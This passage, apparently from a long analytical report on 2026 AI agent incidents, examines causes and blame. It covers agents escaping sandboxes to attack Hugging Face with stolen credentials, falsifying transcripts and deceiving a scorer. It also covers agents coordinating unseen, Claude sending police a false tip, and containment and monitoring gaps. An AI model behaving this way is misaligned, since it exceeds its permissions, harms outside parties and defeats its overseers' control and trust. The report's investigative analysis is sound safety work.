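Misconfiguration explains the internet access in Irregular's tests and probably in the Kimi K3 test. AISI's faulty prompts were also misconfigurations, but they had nothing to do with internet access, and agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. So the press claim is false as a general statement.

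The senator's letter to Meta makes the opposite mistake by referring to the models' "successful efforts" to get online from several supposedly sealed environments, although the models in Irregular's tests had no barrier to overcome. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, more carefully separates tests where an agent finds a hole from those where people leave a connection open, and from two other kinds of case. AISI's incident fits none of his four categories, because the people running the test had chosen to allow the access.

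### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in one case Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

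Persistence explains the best-known case less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. Nothing in the published description suggests that it had to get around a restriction. A person with the same assignment would probably have known not to send the police a false tip, so the model's judgment was poor. But anyone who lets a model act on random live websites should expect it to reach some where a made-up entry could do harm, so the design of the assignment looks at least as important as persistence.

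The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families," the department said in its statement.

Anthropic's word "minimal" accurately describes the result. The police found the tip in their records marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. But the police object that a company's model sent false information to a murder inquiry without the company knowing. The tip site's spam handling prevented the harm, not Anthropic, just as a careful maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's test. The Davis-Besse incident also had minimal consequences, and people who judged it by those consequences missed the warning.

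Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the discovery took the company more than two months, so the police must have heard within about three weeks after that. Three weeks is still slow for notifying the police, but better monitoring could have removed most of the delay, while faster notification would have removed only a small part. Members of the US House have asked Anthropic for its rules on when it must tell affected parties about an incident, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. To address the longer part of the delay, they would also need to ask how quickly it expects to discover incidents.

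### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. At first sight this does not match its own diagnosis, because if Claude tends to work around restrictions, disconnecting it removes the opportunity but not the tendency. Anthropic had made this point in August, when it wrote that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

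Cutting the connection was still a sound first step, because Anthropic can do it in a day, for every model at once, without knowing why any of them misbehaved. Railway's delay on deletions after the PocketOS loss worked in the same way. Retraining takes much longer and may not work, but Anthropic also said publicly that it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

The suspension is a limited remedy because it covers only evaluations. Anthropic's report also concerned internal use, and its employees and customers still need agents that can go online. An agent's habit of working around restrictions matters more in that work than in a test, as PocketOS found with an agent running on Claude.

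Testing offline can also hide the problem, because it doesn't show what a model would do on a real website. Both AISI and Irregular argue that some tests need the internet to be realistic. Anthropic could build copies of ordinary websites, with forms that have no real effect, and count how often Claude ignores a restriction before and after the new training. Without this count, a drop in incidents after October might only reflect the move to offline testing.

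## How the chosen cause changes the lessons

The cause a company names for an incident affects where else it looks for problems, though it does not fully determine what the company repairs. In October, Anthropic blamed its models' persistence and then took its tests offline. The Hugging Face intrusion has the longest public record of the 2026 incidents, and at least three explanations of it are consistent with the facts.

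### Three explanations of the Hugging Face intrusion

In an operator-error account, the cause is the mistake OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June, when they traced an alert to agents moving through the research network and advised that the run could continue. The lesson is then to give staff better instructions, such as a rule to stop any agent found outside its sandbox. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule, which takes little effort to implement.

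Different advice that day probably would not have prevented the intrusion, though. According to Wijk and colleagues, the incident began with test runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, and stopping the June run would not have stopped those. OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The advice of 27 June matters mainly if halting the run would have made someone ask whether the hacking tests should continue, and there is no public evidence on whether it would have.

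A model-focused account treats the agents' actions as the cause. They knew that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway, so the lesson is to train them differently, for example by rewarding them for stopping when a task is broken. Some of the evidence for this account predates the July attack. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July attack. If the two events were separate, the agents' willingness to use strangers' credentials did not depend on the tests that OpenAI ran in July. No one yet knows whether different training would have prevented the attack.

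A systemic account covers both of these and what made them likely. An investigator using CAST would examine at least the following parts of the organisation.

| Area | Documented | Unknown | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible | Whether anyone considered removing them | Check that tasks have solutions, and let agents give up |
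| Rewards | Training rewarded some break-ins and some use of improvised message channels | How much this contributed in July | Look for rewarded break-ins while training is under way |
| Credentials | Agents in many separate runs shared one credential until early July | Who chose this, and why | Give each run its own credential |
| Authority to halt tests | OpenAI is now clarifying who can pause a run and who can approve a restart | Whether the on-call staff could have halted the June run, and who approved the restart on 7 July | Name the people who decide |
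| Outside oversight | Outside researchers studied the agents afterwards, at OpenAI's invitation | Whether anyone outside the teams involved heard the warnings of May and June | Report containment failures to someone independent of the tests |

OpenAI's findings about rewards also matter for monitoring. During one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted these messages would have shown little change.

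The most important gaps concern why people made their decisions. OpenAI explains that it gave agents a package service because some of their work needed outside software, and that it weighed this need against the threat as it understood it at the time. CAST investigators want this sort of reasoning for every decision, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable for the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. It is now building a tool to halt tests quickly by type, so staff may have had no easy way to do this in June. If so, better instructions alone would have been hard to follow. The systemic account offers the most lessons, but several of them rest on guesses about what OpenAI's staff knew and could do.

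### An open path and a willing model

One common way to choose between causes is to ask whether the accident would have happened without each of them. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If the agents had been unable to leave their sandboxes, they could not have attacked Hugging Face. If they had all been unwilling, like the few that read the message board and left, they would not have attacked it either. Both conditions were necessary, so the test cannot settle whether to blame the containment or the model.

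Railway accidents raise the same difficulty. Elliott's *Bexley train crash* describes a goods train that derailed on a bridge with rotted timbers under the track. The wagon that came off was more than 30 percent too heavy for the line, and the train was going about 37 percent too fast. Elliott thinks all three faults were probably necessary. If so, the people who maintained the track, loaded the wagon and drove the train could each have prevented the accident, and the but-for test gives no reason to start with any one of them.

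The test works better for ruling causes out. For example, the shared credential was not necessary for the July message board, because OpenAI had already removed the credential.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turned the but-for test into an experiment. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran five current models on them, with and without the hazard that each report blamed. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent of runs without it. In the rebuilt Replit deletion, the reported hazard was that development work and the live site shared a database. The models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database, and in none of the 15 runs where the software's tests used a temporary one.

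The design of the experiment nearly guarantees this result, so it supports blaming the setup less strongly than it seems to. Wang and colleagues require that once the hazard is gone, the agent cannot cause the harm, whatever it does. Their comparison can therefore show that a hazard mattered, but not that it mattered more than the model did.

When the hazard stays the same and only the model changes, the model looks like the cause. In eight rebuilds of incidents where an agent had broken an explicit instruction, the two GPT-5.6 models never caused harm. The other three models caused harm in 23 to 30 percent of runs, though the number of runs was fairly small. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic. When the company replicated its incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

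### What can be changed, by whom and at what cost

Several causes can each be necessary, so the practical question is which ones someone can change. Disconnecting a test from the internet is quick, as Anthropic's response in October showed, but it protects only that test. Retraining is slower and leaves some bad behaviour in place, as Anthropic's 30 percent figure shows, but the improvement remains when other people use the model. Writing a rule that lets on-call staff halt a run costs almost nothing, but false alarms take up research time, and staff will hesitate to use the rule unless managers have accepted that loss beforehand. Outside oversight is probably the slowest to arrange, because it needs a government or someone else with leverage over the company.

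Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest which easy changes work. They rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their task. When the agents' configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests on it. When it listed a read-only copy instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In other runs the prompt forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. The higher rate does not show that the rule backfired, because those runs also included a sentence about scoring that the original setup lacked. The experiment did not test whether agents would go on to attack anyone.

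Instructions can work better when they are specific. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would wipe the live database. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 2 percent of runs. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate ranged from 83 to 98 percent across the models. This qualifies Crane's conclusion, after the PocketOS deletion, that written instructions are only advice. However, whoever writes such a warning must already know about the hazard, and could often remove the hazard instead.

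Ezell and colleagues use a similar standard to sort causes. They accept that one fault can fit several categories, and recommend choosing the category that best helps an analyst find something to change. If a badly designed reward caused an agent to misbehave, for example, the developer could redesign the reward or explain the task's goal more clearly.

Investigators risk starting from the available repair and working back to the cause it fixes. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields and found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level where somebody could apply a practical remedy at the time. They warn that this can hide the wider picture. They also found that the obstacles to basing remedies on the findings looked more like the organisational factors that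 contribute to accidents than like flawed thinking.

*The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a study of 108 Swedish investigators, adds that the stage of proposing remedies was comparatively brief and generally poorly supported. Both studies rely on investigators' accounts of their own work, but they give a good reason to list the causes before asking who can change them. A company that asks only what it can change itself will miss causes that a regulator, supplier or customer could remove.

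### The cases compared

The accounts of the main incidents differ more in the causes they name than in the repairs that followed.

| Case | Author of the account | First cause named | Stopping point | Main remedy | Later revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | NTSB | Test driver's inattention | Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight | Safety management at Uber, government review of testing | No |
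| Kiro outage | Amazon | User error | An access role that was too broad | Peer review for access to live systems | No |
| Replit deletion | Replit | A product that let its agent delete live data | Replit's own design | Separate development and live databases | No |
| PocketOS deletion | Railway | An agent's request treated like any script's | Railway's own tokens and deletion rules | A delay before deletions take effect | No |
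| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | An unknown software flaw and models fixated on the test | Tasks, training and controls, with staff decisions left for later | Containment, monitoring, retraining and rules for halting runs | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Wijk and colleagues | Impossible tasks that led agents to cheat | The agents and the test | OpenAI's remedies were out of scope | No |
| Claude's break-ins during Irregular's tests | Anthropic | A misconfigured test | Operations in July, training decisions by September | Verified isolation, live monitoring, changed training | Yes |
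| Muse Spark break-in | Meta | Misconfiguration by Irregular | The contractor | None announced | Not publicly |
| Break-ins at a real domain | Irregular | An engineer's failure to spot the domain | Its own checks | Test disabled, more manual review | Not publicly |
| AISI's test | AISI | Persistent agents and a hard task | Its own outdated judgment about internet access | Live monitoring and limits on access | Not publicly |
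| Kimi K3 test | Frontier Security | A leaky sandbox and a model with weak guardrails | The testing toolkit's settings | Tools that block the internet by default | Not publicly |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic | Claude's persistence | The model's tendencies | No live internet in internal tests | Not publicly |

Amazon blamed a user, Replit blamed its own product and Anthropic blamed its models' persistence, but all three responded early on by limiting what an agent could access or do unchecked. The named cause therefore seems to have little effect on the first fix, which is usually the quickest one available. It matters more for what the company does next. Anthropic found the training decision that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour only because it kept investigating after blaming the configuration. Meta blamed only its contractor and announced no change to its own testing.

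Self-interest explains why some accounts stop at the cause they do. Amazon and Meta each gave an account that did not blame a product the company wanted people to trust. But Replit, Railway and AISI all voluntarily named faults of their own. Replit and Railway had customers to reassure. AISI had no product to protect, though it had a reputation as a careful tester.

The NTSB was the only author to trace causes as far as a regulator. It was also the only independent investigator with legal powers to demand records, and its investigation took 20 months. One case is not enough to tell which of these advantages led it to trace causes that far.

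OpenAI and Anthropic were the only authors to revise their accounts substantially. Both had large collections of transcripts to go back to, and both came to put more weight on the models' behaviour and on their own training. In AISI's case, a separate study of the model, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), followed in November. The other authors have not changed their accounts, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since several published little that anyone could check.

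### Whether a better method would help

If investigators tend to find what they look for, a method that makes them look everywhere might produce better lessons. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) applied three methods to the same accident, the February 2007 derailment of an express train at a set of points near Grayrigg in northern England, which killed one passenger. A local track manager had volunteered to inspect the points five days earlier but forgot, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as done. The manager had combined two inspections into one, partly because of staff shortages and limits on access to the track. The company that ran the network did not fully understand how to maintain that type of points.

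Underwood and Waterson used a method based on the Swiss cheese model, then AcciMap, and then STAMP, following the steps of CAST. All three methods required them to examine the whole system, from maintenance workers to the regulator. STAMP showed the system's structure and missing feedback most clearly, but it took about twice as long as either of the others and did not produce a simple diagram. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains usable, which counts against the view of Leveson's school that it is just another chain-of-events model.

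Their study is weaker evidence about lessons than it may seem, because they left out the stage of making recommendations. They also took all their facts from a single official report, which contained nothing about the national government's role. They therefore left that level of the AcciMap empty and could not tell whether years of reorganisation had made the railway more dangerous. An analyst who applies CAST to the Hugging Face intrusion using public documents faces the same limits, and can see that the reasons for the restart on 7 July are missing but cannot supply them.

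Adding investigators does not necessarily help either. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compared three inquiries into the death of a heart patient at a Swedish university hospital in 2010. Staff had moved the patient to another intensive care unit because beds were running short, and a nurse found the patient lifeless that night. The hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages, the health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81. All three traced the death to departures from normal practice close to it in time and place, although the researchers had thought that bodies with different purposes might reach different conclusions. This is only one case, but it shows that independent inquiries can all overlook more distant causes.

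Investigators' training may be part of the reason. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) examined railway accident reports from three Scandinavian countries. The reports covered equipment and front-line staff much more than organisations or regulators, and interviews suggested that this emphasis reflected the investigators' own expertise. The Hugging Face inquiries partly fit this pattern. The researchers from METR and Redwood specialise in model behaviour and focused their explanations on it, although the terms of their access also steered them towards it.

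### Methods for AI incidents

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage and notes that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. The framework of Ezell and colleagues is a good guide to what an agent's developer should record. Its three categories cover the agent's design, circumstances and errors, but none has an obvious place for a staff member who sees a warning and lets a test continue. An aviation scheme that they cite as a model has levels for supervision and organisational influences, which would be worth adding.

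Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents and separately rated how sure they were that an AI agent had acted and how sure they were of the explanation, two questions that public accounts often conflate. For both the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four incidents, they had high confidence that an agent had acted and medium confidence in the explanation. They note that Anthropic's revision changed only the causal explanation, not the attribution.

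They also borrow a theory from criminology that explains crimes by opportunity and the lack of a capable guard, leaving motive aside. This is useful in practice because a company can remove an opportunity before anyone has settled why its model took it. But they studied only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and no cases in which an agent in similar conditions stayed within its limits. They acknowledge that their study cannot show that those conditions cause incidents.

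Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents shows how researchers' interests can shape the lessons. In it, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on agents used prompt injection, which means planting hidden instructions in material an agent will read. Only two of the 72 incidents that had caused real harm involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. In those 62, agents doing ordinary tasks missed a hazard such as a shared database, so defences against planted instructions would not have helped. AI models did most of the sorting, but one author checked a random sample of 30 and agreed with every label.

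Other researchers are adapting Leveson's methods. Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) starts from incidents in public databases, which often lack the internal details that CAST needs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA, a related method for finding hazards before an accident, to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. It leaves open whether the method can cover very advanced AI.

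*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more sceptical. It warns that an analysis is valid only within the boundary the analysts draw, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people may mistake it for proof of safety. For instance, an analysis of the July intrusion that covered only OpenAI would leave out the two flaws in Hugging Face's software that let the agents in.

*AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what groups of agents did. Investigators could use these records for a blame-free analysis, and courts or insurers could use them to divide responsibility. That would partly answer Nader's complaint that systemic accounts leave nobody answerable. But a record of the agents' actions would not explain why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, so investigators would still have to interview them.

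## The public argument over who or what was to blame

On 29 August 2026, three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators reported on the Hugging Face intrusion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in what he called plain English. He wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had formed at OpenAI and that the second had attacked Hugging Face. The two official reports came to nearly 130 pages, so his essay was probably the longest account that many people read. Within a day it had started an argument about anthropomorphism, which Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) explained to executives as giving human traits, such as intent or desire, to something that isn't human. The argument was also about blame, because many of Patel's critics thought his account excused OpenAI.

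People had argued about the wording since July. Newport collected early coverage, including a report in The Hill that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" and an Associated Press joke about James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*. The computer scientist Alan Woodward, who later criticised Irregular's account of its own failures, told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. By September, Rao described commentators at one extreme who saw the beginnings of a machine civilization and others at the opposite extreme who saw an ordinary security failure, with badly confined software and exposed credentials. A third group thought that anyone who trains and tests models in this way should expect such behaviour.

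### The case against the company

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's essay "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth objects to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and "died trying" because he thinks agents feel nothing and were never alive. He argues that such language distracts people from the lax sandboxing and testing that let the attack happen, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

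Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, said in a PBS interview published by Brangham and Norris that OpenAI "really screwed up" by neither confining its agents properly nor watching them. He read out a message in which an agent called its own attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", and said a monitor should have picked that up.

Marcus is right about the monitoring, since OpenAI had suitable monitors and did not use them in these tests. But OpenAI had cut the agents' direct internet connection, so he overstates when he says it did not do basic sandboxing. Its sandbox relied on one shared service that turned out to have unknown flaws. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also overstates when she says that basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. Better engineering would have made it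 much less likely, which is enough to support her criticism of the company.

The hedge fund investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus also quotes, mocked the word "civilizations". In his version, OpenAI let thousands of agents write to a shared drive, and the agents then found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left in public. Both statements are roughly true, but they explain only how the agents communicated and got started, not how they went on to run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

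Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, gives a more careful version of the engineering explanation. He compares a model to a brain in a vat because it can affect the world only through the tools its surrounding software provides. He therefore places the underlying cause in that software, and recommends keeping records of agents' actions where the agents can't change them. This is good advice, particularly here, because some agents falsified their transcripts. But although the tools determine what an agent can do, what it tries to do with them also matters.

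The economist Christian Catalini blamed competition between AI companies, the proposed cause furthest removed from the agents themselves. "Follow the money," he wrote in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He argued that companies are racing to build better models, so anything that slows them down, including security, works against their strongest incentive. This argument is close to Rasmussen's theory of drift. It is a plausible explanation of why the tests resumed on 7 July, but OpenAI has not given a reason, and no published document connects the decision to competition.

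### The case for human terms

Patel answered his critics in an addendum. He sees no value in refusing to talk about intention and collaboration "when a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts". He added that he would not hesitate to call aliens a civilization if they behaved as the agents did, and that the agents had called themselves a "collective".

Others defended human terms as a way of anticipating what models will do. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", since people who think of models as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. An OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon said that picturing "guys living in computers" would probably prepare people better for the future than the alternative. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that people can take human terms too far, but thought avoiding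 them was usually the larger mistake. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used human terms in *Import AI 471* (2026) to describe what frightened him, in particular how the agents communicated and their "kind of selflessness".

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI governance researcher also at Google DeepMind, took the opposite view. In a post reproduced in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), she urged researchers to be scientifically, mathematically and philosophically rigorous and to drop "loaded language" such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". She was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity. He had described the agents as altruistic towards the swarm.

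Some human terms are more useful than others. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, they would be expected to keep going after they had the flag, and most of them did. This explanation can also be tested by telling the agents how the scoring really works and seeing whether they stop. Seth's comparison with water finding its way down a slope gives no such prediction or test. His claim that agents do what their code tells them is also misleading, because no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. The agents' tendencies came from training, and a few agents that read the same message board refused to take part.

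The phrase "giddy with excitement" doesn't help a reader predict an agent's next action. Whether the agent felt anything is a separate question that neither official report settles. "Died" is worse because it suggests a permanent loss, when in fact a run ended and OpenAI could have started another copy of the same model.

"Sacrifice" is harder to judge. Some agents submitted their work early, risking their own result, so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. In the messages Patel quotes, one agent reasoned that its own "utility" might already be "near zero", so it had little to lose. Another had a large budget left, weighed it against the benefit to the others, and gave it up. An engineer could write that some agents gave up their own chances to get information for others, without leaving out anything that matters for safety. "Coordination-collapse", one of Kasirzadeh's suggested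 technical terms, would describe this behaviour poorly, because hundreds of agents coordinated successfully for days.

Even critics of human terms find them hard to avoid. Marcus told PBS that there isn't really an everyday vocabulary for these systems without them. Gizmodo's reporter admitted using "groupthink" and "altruism" in earlier coverage of the hack. The writer Jon Stokes saw a split between companies, with Google staff treating AI more like a normal technology and Anthropic staff humanising it. Hurley found that this theory doesn't hold up well. Shevlin and Kasirzadeh, both at Google DeepMind, disagree about human terms. At OpenAI, Roon favours them, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the technology a tool and describes human terms as an understandable temptation.

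### What the wording left out

The best evidence for Seth's worry about distraction is an omission in Patel's essay. Patel writes that the people at OpenAI responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that agents had built a communication network. OpenAI said this only of its leaders, and Patel does not mention the staff who had seen the message board in May and on 27 June. He describes a secret society hidden from everyone at OpenAI, so readers do not learn that some staff knew about it and did not stop it.

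Words like "conspiracy" and "omertà", the Mafia's code of silence, add to this impression. They are based on the finding that almost none of the agents considered telling a human and none did. Wijk and colleagues found agents whose stated aim was to deceive the scorer, but they reported no agreement to keep quiet, which a code of silence requires.

Patel also wrote that nobody could rule out from public evidence that agents had copied their own weights, the files that make up a model, out of OpenAI. Roon replied that the machines the agents took over were separate from those with access to the weights. Patel added the reply to his essay and deferred to Roon on the details, but called it "crazy" that the public doesn't know them. He pointed out that nobody had independently investigated the takeover of 19 July.

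Avoiding human terms can hide facts too. Higgins (2026) argued in October, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, that journalists had uncritically accepted the industry's story about powerful agents. He wrote that later reporting showed the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking", but were poorly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right that they were poorly restricted, but using stolen credentials to run commands on another company's servers is hacking, whatever one thinks about machine minds, and Hugging Face had to respond to it as such.

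Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that words like "understanding" and "wanting" bring in unstated assumptions about sentience. She extends the argument to the companies, objecting to the word "labs" because it makes commercial businesses sound neutral. This second point deserves more attention than it gets, because a reader who pictures a laboratory may think of the July tests as research that went wrong and forget that one of the two models involved went on sale the same month.

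### Whether expected behaviour is alarming

Stokes argued that people should have expected all of this, except perhaps the attempts to alter the records, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his article. Alderson had made a similar argument in July in *The first known runaway AI agent*. He wrote that models often find ways to game tests, and that ExploitGym asks them to attack things with the usual safeguards switched off, so the attack on Hugging Face "isn't surprising".

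Alderson explains fairly well why a model might look for answers online, but he wrote before the August reports, which describe a good deal that his explanation does not cover. OpenAI's instructions limited the agents to one intended weakness, and most of the attackers already had the flag. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had worried about dangerous AI for years, but she still devoted part of a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to what had surprised her.

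Because of hindsight bias, predictions made before July are much better evidence than claims made afterwards. Some people had made such predictions. Marcus told PBS that he and Nathan Hamiel had published an essay a year or more earlier warning that coding agents built on language models would be a security nightmare. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the findings "exactly what has been predicted", though on more levels at once than he had thought possible.

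Patel had argued the opposite shortly before the report came out. Interviewing Ryan Greenblatt on his podcast that month, he doubted that an AI would build an elaborate deception just to pass a test, that other copies would join in, or that none would report it. Greenblatt was investigating the agents at the time and could not tell him that all three had happened. Patel's doubts show that a well-informed person found the story far-fetched, but the exchange doesn't show that Greenblatt is a good forecaster, since he already knew the answer. The general kind of behaviour was predictable in July, but its scale and the cooperation between copies were much less so.

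Even if Stokes is right that all of it was predictable, there may still be reason for alarm. People in Florida expect hurricanes and still board up their windows. A predictable danger is less worrying only if the people in charge predict it and act, but OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package service. Mowshowitz argues that predictability makes things worse, because if models reliably behave this way when they have a hard goal and no legitimate way to reach it, they will do so many more times.

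Stokes's argument offers some reassurance. If the behaviour depends on known conditions, such as an impossible task and missing safeguards, companies can avoid those conditions. OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT's instructions and software greatly reduce such attacks supports this argument. The PocketOS deletion, which happened during a routine job for a paying customer, is evidence against it.

Stokes also argued, again in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that METR found scheming agents because it believes in them and looks for them. Lundberg and his colleagues made the same point about accident investigators. It is a good reason to be careful about METR's emphasis, but it gives little reason to doubt that about 700 agents joined the attack.

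Fowler (2026), a software engineer, wrote in *Fragments* that Anthropic's discovery of its own three incidents came to his "complete lack of surprise". He still concluded that the companies' controls were inadequate, comparing such incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. His comparison is better than most because investigators of a laboratory leak study both how the virus spreads and how the laboratory handled it, without treating either inquiry as a substitute for the other.

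The claim that the behaviour was expected is also awkward for OpenAI, which had called the combination of events "unexpected". Platformer quoted a July Reuters report in which one anonymous source said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of OpenAI's models. If that is accurate, OpenAI had even more warning than its own timeline shows.

### Whether an agent's choice excuses the company

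Many of the critics fear that readers will blame OpenAI less if they hear that the agents chose to attack. Matthew Kenney, quoted by Hurley, wrote that human terms shift the blame from the company to "some abstract entity". An article from the research institute Brookings argues more generally that responsibility seems more ambiguous when a system "decided" than when a company configured, tested and deployed it. Khlaaf thinks talk of autonomy is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models look powerful.

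The inference would be bad even if the agents had been people. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even when the employees chose to do it. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The court held the decorator liable despite the thief's choice, because the reason for locking the door was to guard against thieves. OpenAI's sandbox was similarly meant to guard against what the agents might do.

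The inference is weaker still with AI agents. A thief can go to prison or repay the money, but an agent can do neither, so shifting blame from the company to the agent leaves nobody to bear it. OpenAI also trained the agents and rewarded some of their break-ins, so the more the attack resulted from the agents' own tendencies, the more the company has to explain about how they got them.

A company may be less responsible for an agent's behaviour if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI might have used that defence in early May, but after the warnings of the next two months, it could no longer do so for the tests that resumed on 7 July.

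Patel and Mowshowitz both fault OpenAI. Patel calls its training "kinda sloppy" and its scorer lazy, and Mowshowitz complains that its technical report contains little reflection on how the company makes decisions. They and Marcus agree more about OpenAI's conduct than their argument about vocabulary suggests. When PBS asked Marcus whether the agents' behaviour was alarming, he said it was.

Companies don't always benefit from describing their AI systems in human terms. Amazon protected its product after the Kiro outage by treating the agent as an ordinary tool, while OpenAI's emphasis on its models drew attention away from its staff. Because a company can use either kind of description to avoid criticism, checking which decisions an account leaves out is better than counting how often it uses human terms.

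### Experiments on wording and blame

Experiments can test whether readers blame a company less when they hear about rogue agents. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky reported some of the best-known experiments on how wording affects blame in *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010). They gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In one, a diner "toppled the candle", and in the other the candle toppled. Students who read the first version blamed the diner more and wanted her to pay $247 more on average, an increase of 36 percent.

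Fausey and Boroditsky then asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, at which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Those who read that he "tore the bodice" set his share of the fine 53 percent higher than those who read that the bodice tore. The wording affected even people who watched the video.

These results apply only partly to the Hugging Face dispute. They suggest that a reader will blame the agents more after reading that "agents attacked Hugging Face" than after reading that "an intrusion occurred". Seth and Kenney's argument also depends on the claim that blaming the agents more means blaming OpenAI less. The restaurant study doesn't test that claim, because it had only one person to blame.

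In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo tested how people assign blame when an AI system is involved in a moral wrong. Participants read stories based on real events, and in some experiments Joo varied how human the system seemed, for instance by giving it a name, an age and a hobby. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. They also put less blame on the company when they ranked everyone involved against each other, but they did not blame the company less when they rated each party separately.

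Kenney's fear therefore seems justified when people treat blame as a fixed amount to divide up, as the jury did after the Cali crash, and much less so when they don't. A headline about whether OpenAI or its agents were at fault encourages readers to divide blame this way. However, the systems in Joo's study were much simpler than OpenAI's agents, and her participants were not experts.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that the public might therefore underreact to faulty software.

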